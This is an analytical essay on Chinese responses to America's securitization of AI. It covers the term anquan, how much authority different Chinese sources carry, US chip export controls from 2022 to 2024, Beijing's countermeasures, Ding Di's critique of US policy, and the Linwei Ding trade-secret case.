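# How China Reads the American Treatment of AI as a National Security Matter

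## Securitization, the Chinese word anquan, and who speaks for China

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export controls, began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, citing national security. Since then Americans have acted in the name of security in four main ways. The largest is export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods, software and technology or require a license for it. Federal prosecutors have charged people with taking AI secrets to China. Researchers and government advisers have urged AI companies to guard their work as the state guards weapons programs, and the Defense Department has signed contracts with those companies.

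Chinese officials, state media and scholars have responded at length, mostly with hostility, to the American treatment of AI as a national security matter. Their responses bear on whether American pressure hardened China's drive to build its own chips and models, and whether the two governments can still work together on the dangers of AI. The main Chinese accusation borrows an idea from security studies, so its wording needs careful reading. The sources also need to be weighed differently, because a ministry speaks for China more than a professor in Shanghai does.

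### What securitization means

In securitization, a speaker with some authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, usually the nation. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency bans. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of this process in a 1998 book, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies it to the United States. In the case of the chip controls, the speaker is an American administration, the threat is Chinese military use of AI, the audience is Congress, industry and the allies, and the exceptional measure is a ban on a profitable and otherwise legal trade.

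The theory does not assess whether a threat is real. A government can securitize a genuine danger, so calling a policy securitization does not show that the policy is wrong. It can also securitize an issue without speech, by handling it as a threat.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied securitization in 25 American texts from government bodies, scientists, think tanks, CNN and *The New York Times*, tagging passages with thirty codes such as "adversary" and "regulation". They found two ways of talking about AI in the government documents. The first treats it as a threat, naming an enemy, pressing for haste and justifying exceptional steps. The second describes conditions that might lead to harm and proposes precautions. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, takes the first approach. It refers to China 696 times, and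 militarization accounts for 10.67 percent of its coded passages, compared with 3.34 percent for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounts for 1.60 percent and regulation for 20.32 percent.

Most of the scientists' statements present humanity, rather than the United States, as under threat. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, instead describes a "free world" in danger from rivals such as China. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.

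The study's sample of twenty-five texts is small and hand-picked, and it ends before Trump's second term. The study tentatively links threat language to Trump and risk language to Biden, but calls the evidence inconclusive. The distinction may also have mattered less in Beijing than it does in the texts, because Biden, whose executive order reads like risk management, also imposed the 2022 chip controls. A Chinese official who judged Washington by its rules would have had little reason to notice the milder language.

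A national framing can also serve a shared interest. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a trained AI model. Washington might order companies to secure their weights purely to stop China from copying them, but the same protections would also keep terrorists from getting them.

### Anquan

English separates safety, which concerns accidents and faults, from security, which usually implies an attacker. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out. The phrase 人工智能安全, literally "AI anquan", can therefore refer to preventing a model from malfunctioning, keeping hackers out of a data center, or stopping AI-generated rumors from unsettling society. Translators have to choose between the two English words, and an American who reads "AI safety"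 in a translation may understand something narrower than the Chinese drafters meant.

The Chinese term for securitization is *anquanhua* (安全化), formed by adding a suffix to *anquan*. Chinese scholars use the term much as Western ones do, and Ding (2023), in *美国对华关系安全化评析* ("On the securitization of US relations with China"), grants that securitization is not bad in itself. The complaint is about *fan anquanhua* (泛安全化), which adds the prefix *fan* (泛), "over-broad", and means extending security to everything. The official version of the charge, 泛化国家安全概念, usually appears in English as "overstretching the concept of national security". Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, makes this charge against unnamed "individual countries" over AI.

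The Chinese remedy also has a stock name, *keji zili ziqiang* (科技自立自强), or self-reliance in science and technology. The policy goal is to master core technologies at home so that no foreign government can cut off China's access to them. This is plainly a security goal, though the phrase does not contain the word *anquan*.

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure how thoroughly official texts mix the meanings of anquan. They collected American, EU and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their software recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding window of fifteen words. They kept the pairs that appeared more often than chance would predict, along with some very common pairs involving key words like "safety", and drew a network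 for each jurisdiction, with terms as points and pairs as lines.

Degree centrality is the share of the other terms in a network to which a term is directly linked. Anquan scores 0.286, the highest value in the Chinese network. The published scores are all multiples of 1/49, which implies that each network has fifty terms and that anquan is directly linked to 14 of the other 49. The highest-scoring term is "risk" in the American network, at 0.388, and "high risk" in the European one, at 0.367. Anquan is most strongly associated with "stability", "evaluation" and "rights and interests", while "safety" is associated with "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts and with "health" in the European ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that Chinese policy joins the technical safety of AI systems to the security of state and society, and that governments that all promise AI safety are regulating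 different things under the same name.

Guo and Zhang's reading is plausible, but the numbers support less of it than they think. "Safety" scores the same 0.286 in both English-language networks. Anquan ranks first in its own network partly because it means both "safety" and "security". "Security" has 12 links of its own in each English network, so a merged term might have ranked first there too. Guo and Zhang also describe anquan as the only bridge between technical and political terms. A standard measure of bridging is betweenness, which is roughly the share of shortest routes between other terms that pass through a given term. In their appendix, however, anquan has a betweenness of 0.051, compared with 0.298 for "R&D" and 0.286 for "algorithm".

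The twenty words most closely associated with anquan include "society" but not the Chinese word for "state" or "country". The study therefore better supports a link between AI safety and social order inside China, and has little bearing on how Chinese officials see the United States. It acknowledges that policy texts record how governance should work rather than how officials enforce it. It also does not list its documents in full, and its American results for "safety" are based on only 26 occurrences of the word.

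Beijing accuses Washington of securitizing AI, but it also does so itself. Zeng (2021) argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, and that old anxieties about technological weakness and the survival of the regime made this easy. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) describes Chinese worries after ChatGPT appeared about losing ground to the United States and about ideological control at home, and traces the Chinese rules on generative AI to the wish for domestic stability. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI, as Hengesbaugh reports in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*.

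### One ministry sentence

In September 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opened an anti-dumping investigation into certain American analog chips. Before discussing the case, MOFCOM accused the US government of having "overstretched the concept of national security", abusing export controls, and using "long-arm jurisdiction" to "maliciously block and suppress" China's chip products and AI industry.

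By complaining that national security is being overstretched, the ministry implies that the concept has proper limits, and so accepts that states may restrict some trade on security grounds. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is the complaint that Washington enforces its own law on companies outside its territory. With "maliciously", the ministry claims that the purpose is to hold back a competitor and that security is the excuse. In a reply that same month to new American blacklistings, MOFCOM explicitly used the word "pretext".

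The ministry does not say which controls it means or where national security properly ends, so readers cannot use its sentence to tell acceptable controls from unacceptable ones. It offers no evidence of motive and does not address the American argument that advanced chips have military uses. The legal case that follows rests on a 37 percent rise in imports between 2022 and 2024 and a 52 percent fall in their price, not on the accusation. One can reasonably suspect retaliation, but the ministry never describes the case that way.

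The phrase is also too common to reveal much. MOFCOM (2026) applied it to American telecom and product-testing rules. In November 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a Chinese university's reported purchase of Nvidia H200 chips, which American controls cover. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not know about the case but still objected to the overstretching of national security, according to the Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

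The wording around the stock charge is more informative than the charge itself. On November 17, 2026, both ministries used the charge to condemn a new American rule on remote access to advanced chips. (One English version says "generalized" instead of "overstretched"; "generalized" is closer to the literal Chinese.) Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry promised "necessary steps". MOFCOM went further by threatening countermeasures if Washington persisted, but it also appealed for consultation, according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

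MOFCOM also invokes national security to justify its own export controls. On June 22, 2026, it banned exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. MOFCOM (2026) said the ban was meant to "safeguard national security and interests", and also described it as a response to Washington's list of "Chinese military companies".

### Who speaks for China

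Foreign analysts of Chinese politics have long sorted official texts by rank. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes the method of Michael Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese foreign policy. His basic rule, which he took from fellow specialist Alice Miller, is that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy. The table extends that rule to the sources that matter for AI, in rough order of authority.

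| Source | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by top leaders | The line that lower officials must follow | How or when anyone will carry it out |
| Ministry statements | The government's public position on a given American measure | Private debate, or action that no order has yet put into effect |
| *People's Daily* editorials and major *Qiushi* articles | The Party leadership's priorities | The details of policy |
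| Pen-name commentaries in those outlets | Arguments that Party editors want in print | A decision by the leadership |
| Xinhua, the state news agency | Official wording and its timing | Anything above the rank of the person it quotes |
| *Global Times* | Nationalist opinion that the authorities tolerate or encourage | Government intentions |
| University and think-tank scholars | Ideas within reach of policymakers | Official agreement with those ideas |

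An editorial in *People's Daily* ranks high because the newspaper belongs to the Party's Central Committee. Articles under pen names are harder to rank. Many of the newspaper's commentaries on foreign affairs carry the byline Zhong Sheng (钟声), which sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the center", and Swaine at first treated them as nearly authoritative. The China Project notes in an update that Swaine reclassified them in a later paper as the most prominent of the non-authoritative sources. Qing Yuan, the byline on the *Qiushi* essay, is also a pen name. *Qiushi* also prints speeches by Xi Jinping, so readers can't judge an article's authority from the journal alone.

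*Global Times* causes the most confusion because foreigners quote it so often. It belongs to the *People's Daily* group but has to earn its own money, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* adds that the authorities have used it to send deliberately vague signals. An angry column might be an official signal or an attempt to attract readers, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. But when the newspaper simply reprints a MOFCOM statement, the statement still carries the ministry's authority.

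Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading Chinese AI researchers, explains that prominent experts generally avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat a message on instruction. They can speak more freely where the leadership has not made up its mind. Their public statements are therefore more informative on unsettled questions, such as how dangerous advanced AI is, than on questions the leadership has settled. Chinese scholars condemn the American chip controls almost unanimously, but this is weak evidence of their private opinions because a scholar who thought the controls reasonable would have trouble publishing that view.

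Censorship also affects who speaks. According to testimony in FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011), the propaganda authorities can dictate what domestic media cover and coordinate with the policy experts who talk to foreign journalists. The testimony recommends asking what the authorities want whenever the message abroad differs from the one at home. The testimony predates Xi's rule, and controls on the press have tightened under him.

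Much of the English-language record was written for foreign readers. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) appeared in the English *Global Times* in September 2026, while Americans were arguing over whether to slow AI down. It cited "Chinese experts" who warned that Washington's anxiety about China was distorting its priorities. The article is good evidence of the case China wanted to make to the world that week, but weak evidence of what Chinese policymakers believed, unless the same argument also appears in Chinese for a Chinese audience. Some arguments meet that standard. Most of the scientists' warnings that Logogram collected come from Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to audiences in China that nobody promoted in English, so they are hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners.

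## Self-reliance and the chip controls, 2015 to 2024

China made technological self-reliance state policy years before Washington restricted its supply of AI chips. In 2014 the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, to invest state money in chipmakers. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for progress in chip design and in packaging, the work of assembling finished chips. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that favors the controls, quotes that plan and the two five-year plans after it to argue that the policy was not a response to American pressure. China-US Focus' *China's Strive for Self-Reliance in Advanced Technology* (2025) instead counts the Big Fund among Beijing's answers to American export curbs. That can be true only of the fund's later funding rounds, because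 the fund is older than the curbs.

Xi (2016), in *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, called foreign control of core technology China's "greatest hidden danger" and compared a company that relies on foreign components to a house on another person's foundation. Some Chinese wanted to abandon foreign technology and start afresh, while others wanted to build on it. Xi thought both positions too absolute. He said China should develop the most crucial technology itself, because money could not buy it, and sort the rest into what it could import safely, what it could import and then improve, and what it could develop with foreigners. He also admitted that heavy spending on core technology had so far produced no very clear results.

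The State Council's AI plan followed in July 2017. It aimed to make China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (Triolo and Goodrich, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, 2018). According to DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*, the plan's principles included using the socialist system to concentrate resources on major projects, but also open-source sharing and a dominant role for the market.

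### ZTE, Huawei and the AI companies

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not build its products without American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. It recovered only because President Trump arranged a new settlement.

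Four days after the order, Xi gave another major speech on information technology. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center* places it in the middle of the trade and technology dispute with Washington. Xi called core technologies "important instruments of the state", and on a factory tour soon afterwards he called for self-reliance and praised what China had built in isolation during the Cold War. The speech also asked for more civil-military integration in information technology, and the official English text in China Daily's *Enhance Cyber Capabilities Through Innovation* (2021) keeps that line. The Chinese phrase, which Americans usually translate as "military-civil fusion", means sharing technology, money and people between civilian and defense industries. It later became a main American argument for the chip controls.

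In 2018, *Science and Technology Daily*, a government newspaper, published a series on 35 "chokepoint" technologies (卡脖子, literally "grabbing by the neck") that foreign suppliers could cut off. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the series traced the worst dependencies to high-end electronic components and special steels, which only a few companies in the United States and similar democracies sold. The newspaper also put much of the blame on China. University breakthroughs rarely reached the market, and despite the doctrine of self-reliance, Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often bought foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones.

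American pressure made that preference riskier. The Asymmetric, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes how action against two leading companies led the Chinese government to look for other weak points, including through an emergency research project from its main science funding body. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment, and Huawei lost its supply of advanced chips from Taiwan.

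In October 2019, BIS listed 28 Chinese organizations, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, citing their alleged part in the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. China's foreign ministry denied the abuses and accused Washington of interfering in the country's internal affairs. The stated reason hardly mattered to Chinese companies choosing suppliers, because any successful technology company could now lose its American parts overnight.

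Beijing reorganized in response to that risk. In 2019 Xi revived the "whole-nation system", a Mao-era way of directing money, officials and laboratories at a few national projects. In 2020 Beijing introduced "dual circulation", which gave priority to domestic demand and innovation while keeping selective ties to world markets. China-US Focus attributes dual circulation partly to Trump's tariffs and export limits. FDD leaves out this cause and describes the doctrine as unprompted. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chokepoint Consortium* reports that Chinese experts then argued that too many departments were still working separately. In early 2023 the Party created a Central Commission for Science and Technology.

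Over a longer period, Chinese patents also came to draw more on Chinese research. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matched phrases in Chinese patents to the scientific articles where they appeared. In technologies that the United States treats as critical, the share of phrases found in Chinese articles rose from 2 percent in 2000 to 24 percent in 2025, while the share found in American articles fell from 31 to 18 percent. These dates are too far apart to show the effect of any single American rule.

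### What the October 2022 rule restricted

Until 2022 Washington had mostly restricted named companies. Its rule of October 7, 2022 applied to all of China and targeted the country's access to computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls this a decisive shift.

BIS first required a license for any chip that exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, so slow connections can leave fast processors idle. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the chips that most AI developers then wanted, exceeded both limits. BIS also required licenses for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It applied these restrictions to certain chips from foreign factories that used American technology, because Chinese buyers could otherwise have ordered them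 from Taiwan.

Other parts of the rule dealt with China's ability to make advanced chips at home. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out which Chinese factories the rule covered:

| Type of chip | Factories covered |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, which do the calculating | Those using three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below |
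| DRAM, a computer's working memory | Those at 18 nanometers half-pitch or less |
| NAND flash, used for storage | Those making chips with 128 layers or more |

A supplier needed a license to send American goods to such a factory. BIS would presume denial if the factory had a Chinese owner and decide case by case if it belonged to a foreign multinational. Parts for building chipmaking equipment in China also needed a license, which made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to replace the American machines.

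The rule also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a license before helping these factories develop or produce chips, even if they shipped nothing from the United States. The equipment controls took effect on the day of the announcement and the limits on American help five days later, so Chinese factories had almost no time to prepare. The chip controls followed on October 21. A temporary license allowed some manufacturing in China to continue if the products were for use outside China.

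BIS justified these controls by citing China's use of such chips in weapons, military planning and surveillance. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge, also mentioned China's wish to lead the world in AI by 2030, the main goal of the 2017 plan. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the ambition itself had become part of the American case.

### Official replies and the WTO complaint

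In September 2022, after Reuters reported that the chip export rule was coming but before it was issued, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of wanting to keep China and other developing countries at the bottom of the industrial chain forever, according to Asia News Network's *US’ planned curbs on chip exports seen as tech hegemony* (2022). On October 8, Mao attributed the rule to America's need to keep its "sci-tech hegemony" and predicted that it would "isolate and backfire", The Independent reported. Mao also said at that briefing that Washington would not be able to stop China's development, according to Jeong's *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*. The familiar charge that Washington overstretches national security appears in the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference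 on October 14, 2022* (2022). None of these remarks addresses the American claims about weapons.

MOFCOM's reply of October 10 was more mixed. *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022) quotes the ministry's complaints about hegemony and damage to supply chains. But the ministry also welcomed the removal of nine Chinese organizations from the Unverified List, which names buyers whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check, and took it as proof that cooperation could work. American officials can make these checks in China only with Beijing's permission, so the ministry was praising cooperation that helps enforce American export controls in the same statement that denounced new ones.

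The China Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members still needed American suppliers, was even milder. It objected to the "arbitrary" interference with trade and worried that Washington was using national security for discriminatory trade policy, but it mostly asked the Americans to return to the industry's existing consultation bodies.

On December 12 China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that Washington was stretching the idea of national security to justify protectionism (Kanth, 2022, *Trade*). At a WTO meeting in November, China had also attacked the rules on foreign-made goods, which it said let the United States dictate other countries' trade with China. The foreign ministry called on other governments to resist American unilateralism (Zhao, 2022, *China calls for countries to stand up to US's abuse of export control*).

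A spokesperson for the US Trade Representative responded that the WTO "is not the appropriate forum" for national security, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). Washington agreed to consultations, the first stage of a dispute, but maintained that security issues lay outside WTO review. It let Taiwan join the talks and refused Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

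China had a respectable legal case. The WTO's main treaty on trade in goods lets a government protect its "essential security interests" only in certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. Days before China filed, a WTO panel had ruled that Trump's steel and aluminum tariffs did not qualify. The case against chip controls was harder to make, because the treaty also exempts trade that supplies a military establishment, even indirectly. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) argues that commercial and dual-use chips and AI models fall outside the exception. Even a ruling for China would have had little force. All seven seats on the WTO's appeals body were empty, according to the WTO's annual report, so the United States could have stalled the case indefinitely by appealing. The complaint was mainly useful for putting China's position on record and presenting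 Beijing as the defender of trade rules, at almost no cost to Chinese companies.

### Wider rules and the first countermeasures

Nvidia adapted to the 2022 limits by designing the A800 and H800 for China. Their slower connections to other chips kept them legal, but they could still calculate fast enough for serious AI work. On October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the limit on connection speed. It now judged chips by their total processing performance and by performance density, roughly the computing power per square millimeter, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many small chips. To stop resale, it also extended license requirements to more than forty other countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with much less computing power but fast memory.

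In December 2024, BIS issued its third big rule, which restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China. AI chips depend on this memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. BIS also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List.

China's official language changed less than the American chip controls did. In October 2023, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and "unilateral bullying", according to Business Today's *China Accuses US of Abusing Export Control on Semiconductors* (2023).

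The Chinese government's actions changed a good deal. In May 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, after what it called a security review. In July MOFCOM announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics, would need licenses. It extended the requirement to some graphite products in October, three days after the second American chip rule. On December 3, 2024, the day after the third rule, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

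The ministry had presented the 2023 licenses as ordinary security controls that targeted no particular country, but the December 2024 ban named the United States. By then Beijing was openly doing what it accused Washington of doing, and the timing leaves little doubt that the ban was retaliation.

The motive for the earlier measures is less certain. MERICS (2024), a German research institute on China, argues that Beijing has its own reasons to control outgoing technology, which are to keep supply chains in China and make the rest of the world depend on them. The official phrase for self-reliance includes *ziqiang*, or "self-strengthening", which MERICS thinks conceals an offensive aim. Xi had already listed "trump card" technologies among the core technologies in 2016. The mineral controls fit both retaliation and this older plan, and Beijing could have had both motives.

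China had also begun to put pressure on individual American companies. When it sanctioned Skydio, a drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan, Skydio lost its only battery supplier, a Chinese subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK. Skydio had to ration batteries and expected to need up to six months to approve a replacement, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. Although the dispute was over Taiwan rather than AI, China had cut a company off from a supplier it depended on, as the United States did when it halted ZTE's operations in 2018.

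### Ding Di's "more invested, more lost"

In late 2023, Ding, a researcher at Tongji University in Shanghai, published a scholarly explanation of American policy in a journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank that advises the government. The paper came out of an Education Ministry project and won a first prize at a forum for doctoral students, so Chinese institutions evidently approved of its argument, though the paper does not represent any ministry's official position.

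Securitization is supposed to be a temporary exception, but in Ding's account it has become Washington's normal practice with China. Ding thinks it damages American interests and asks why it continues anyway.

Ding recalls that in 2005 Robert Zoellick, then a senior American diplomat, invited China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system, and that President Obama welcomed a strong and prosperous China in 2009. By 2017 the Trump administration was calling China a strategic competitor that wanted to revise the world order. Once Americans had accepted China's new identity as a hostile "other", ordinary disagreements began to look like threats.

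American governments then securitized one area after another, starting with trade. Each time, they first tied the subject to national security and then named a "threat agent" to hold responsible for the danger. The Trump administration declared that economic security was national security, defined economic security as steady American profits and control of the world economy, and blamed China's trade practices for endangering both.

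The United States then began to treat scientific cooperation with China as a security threat because Americans believed it was helping China catch up. In October 2021 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned companies and universities about working with Chinese partners in five fields, including AI and semiconductors. Ding writes that under this logic, joint research is a threat because it speeds Chinese progress, which harms America. The United States came to see educational and cultural exchanges the same way, and it expanded the supposed source of the threat from the Chinese government to include Chinese Americans and civic groups friendly to China. President Biden softened this approach somewhat but kept many of the restrictions.

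Ding describes three paradoxes that keep the process going. In the first, Washington needs China's help with many problems but keeps reinforcing China's identity as an enemy, which makes the help harder to get and the problems worse. Ding's example is Biden, who tried in 2019 to describe China as less of an enemy but retreated under public pressure.

The second paradox is that politicians have reason to be tough on China whether or not it makes Americans safer, because toughness wins votes at home and rallies allies abroad. Those who succeed with it use it again, and when the policy disappoints, they conclude they were not tough enough.

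In the third, Washington punishes China and seeks its cooperation at the same time. The punishment costs Americans money. Ding cites an estimate that 245,000 jobs were lost to the trade war and a forecast that American chip companies would lose 8 percent of the world market and 16 percent of their revenue if export controls continued. Yet domestic politics makes it hard for any administration to stop. Ding therefore sums up the whole policy as 投入愈多、损失愈多, "more invested, more lost".

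Ding thinks the harm extends well beyond the two countries. Economic competitors normally try to improve their own abilities, and both sides can grow. When countries compete over security, they worry about survival and relative strength, so weakening a rival starts to seem as good as improving themselves. Other governments learn the same habit, and Ding cites Japan's economic security law and the EU's drive for digital sovereignty.

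Ding doubts that Washington can soon desecuritize its China policy, meaning return these subjects to ordinary politics, and proposes a modest remedy instead. Washington should stop using security to mobilize the public and should manage it as a set of specific risks, through professional institutions and negotiation. The two governments should agree on what each means by security and build a "firewall" to stop one dispute from spreading into others. Ding also hopes for calmer American politics and a more settled international order, though negotiators cannot bring about either.

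### How well the argument explains the controls

Ding's second paradox could explain why a costly policy survives changes of president, and the chip controls did grow from Trump to Biden and again in 2023 and 2024. But it predicts growth whether the policy succeeds or fails, so growth alone cannot confirm it. The details of the rules suggest a more mundane explanation, which is that BIS changed the limits because Nvidia had designed chips to fit under them. Voters' desire for toughness on China is unlikely to explain a choice as technical as measuring performance density. Washington's decision in 2025 to license sales of the H20 to China is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the government cannot back down.

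The evidence of American losses is weak too. The job estimate concerns the trade war. The chip forecast dates from March 2020, two and a half years before the October 2022 rule, and Ding does not discuss that rule. FDD points out that Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion by 2025. Nvidia might have earned even more with free access to China, so its value does not show what the controls cost, but it makes "more lost" hard to defend for the chip industry as a whole.

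The largest gap in Ding's account is Chinese conduct. Ding attributes most of the perceived Chinese threat to the prejudices of American politicians and never examines military-civil fusion. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis by Kot (2025), puts military-civil fusion near the center of its explanation. Kot explains that since the 1990s the United States had approved sales of dual-use goods to civilian buyers in China and refused those that would directly and significantly help the military. That policy works only if officials can tell the two kinds of sale apart. This became harder as Beijing drew private companies closer to the state and civilian industry closer to the military, and Washington moved from restricting particular users to restricting the whole country.

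Kot's account better explains the form of the 2022 rule, without assuming that either side acted in bad faith. Beijing saw its policy as efficient, but the policy made every advanced chip sold in China look like a possible military chip. Kot concedes that the thesis rests on a single case and may draw too neat a contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism.

But it does not fully support the American account either. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that Washington was not seeking to decouple from China, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that the controls were not meant to stifle Chinese modernization. At a briefing six days after the rule, however, BIS linked it to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Arnold & Porter, 2022). Such a lead is a general advantage over China, with no obvious limit. *US Imposes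 Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), by the American law firm Covington, refers to a new approach to "technology containment". Chinese officials could therefore find the idea that Washington wanted to hold China back in American sources.

Some Chinese specialists are less indignant about such motives. He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Analysis of Foreign Technology Export Controls and Response Strategies*, accept security-based export controls as normal international practice and describe restricting key technology to slow down latecomers as ordinary behavior for a leading country. They still condemn using such restrictions to contain China. They advise China to improve its own export controls and develop more technology at home, whereas Ding puts some hope in negotiation.

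FDD is right that China's policy of self-reliance came before the American controls, as Xi's 2016 speech and the Big Fund clearly show. But in the same speech Xi wanted to keep importing whatever China could import safely, and in 2018 Chinese companies were still choosing foreign suppliers for their quality. The controls could change those choices even though they did not create the doctrine, because after October 2022 Chinese companies could no longer reliably buy the most advanced chips.

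Ding's firewall would run into the problem Kot describes. To keep a dispute over weapons from spreading to ordinary trade, American officials would need a way to tell which Chinese buyers were civilian, and Ding does not suggest one. It would take inspections like those that helped nine Chinese organizations get off the Unverified List in October 2022, but on a larger scale. Those inspections depended on Beijing letting American officials in.

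## Spy cases, lab security and the Manhattan Project comparison, 2024 to early 2026

The outcome of the best-known American prosecution over AI secrets also depended on how hard it is to separate Chinese business from the Chinese state. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer (not the Tongji scholar Ding Di), with stealing trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China. Americans who wanted tighter security at AI companies soon cited the case, and some compared what they wanted to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb.

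### The case against Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding in 2019, and he worked on the systems that let thousands of AI chips act as one computer. Google designs its own AI chips, partly to depend less on Nvidia, and Ding could read internal documents about them.

According to The Wire China, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. He began in May 2022, the month he first spoke by video with Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing startup Rongshu. In June Yuan offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. Yuan later asked whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was after a person had left the job. By December 2023 he had uploaded more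 than 1,200 documents, and prosecutors said 105 of them were trade secrets.

In 2023 Ding founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that gives startups money and training in return for shares. Prosecutors said he named a Google vice president he had never met as a reference, set up a fake email account in the vice president's name and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus expected to interview the vice president by phone. That November, while still working for Google in California, he presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build a cluster of tens of thousands of AI chips. In late December Google received a tip about his activities, and officers broke down his door on January 6, 2024.

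Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had made the notes to remember his own work, and that many engineers in Silicon Valley plan a startup before they quit their jobs. The prosecution had no evidence that he forwarded the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them, but it argued that a product video he had shared with MiraclePlus showed technology that Google had built.

The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced it with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the crime will benefit a foreign government. To support the espionage charges, they could point to his application to a Chinese government talent program, his discussion of a 10 million yuan investment with a state-owned company in Shanghai, and his list of prospective customers, which included the state-owned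 supercomputer maker Sugon. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*, describes the thefts as "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

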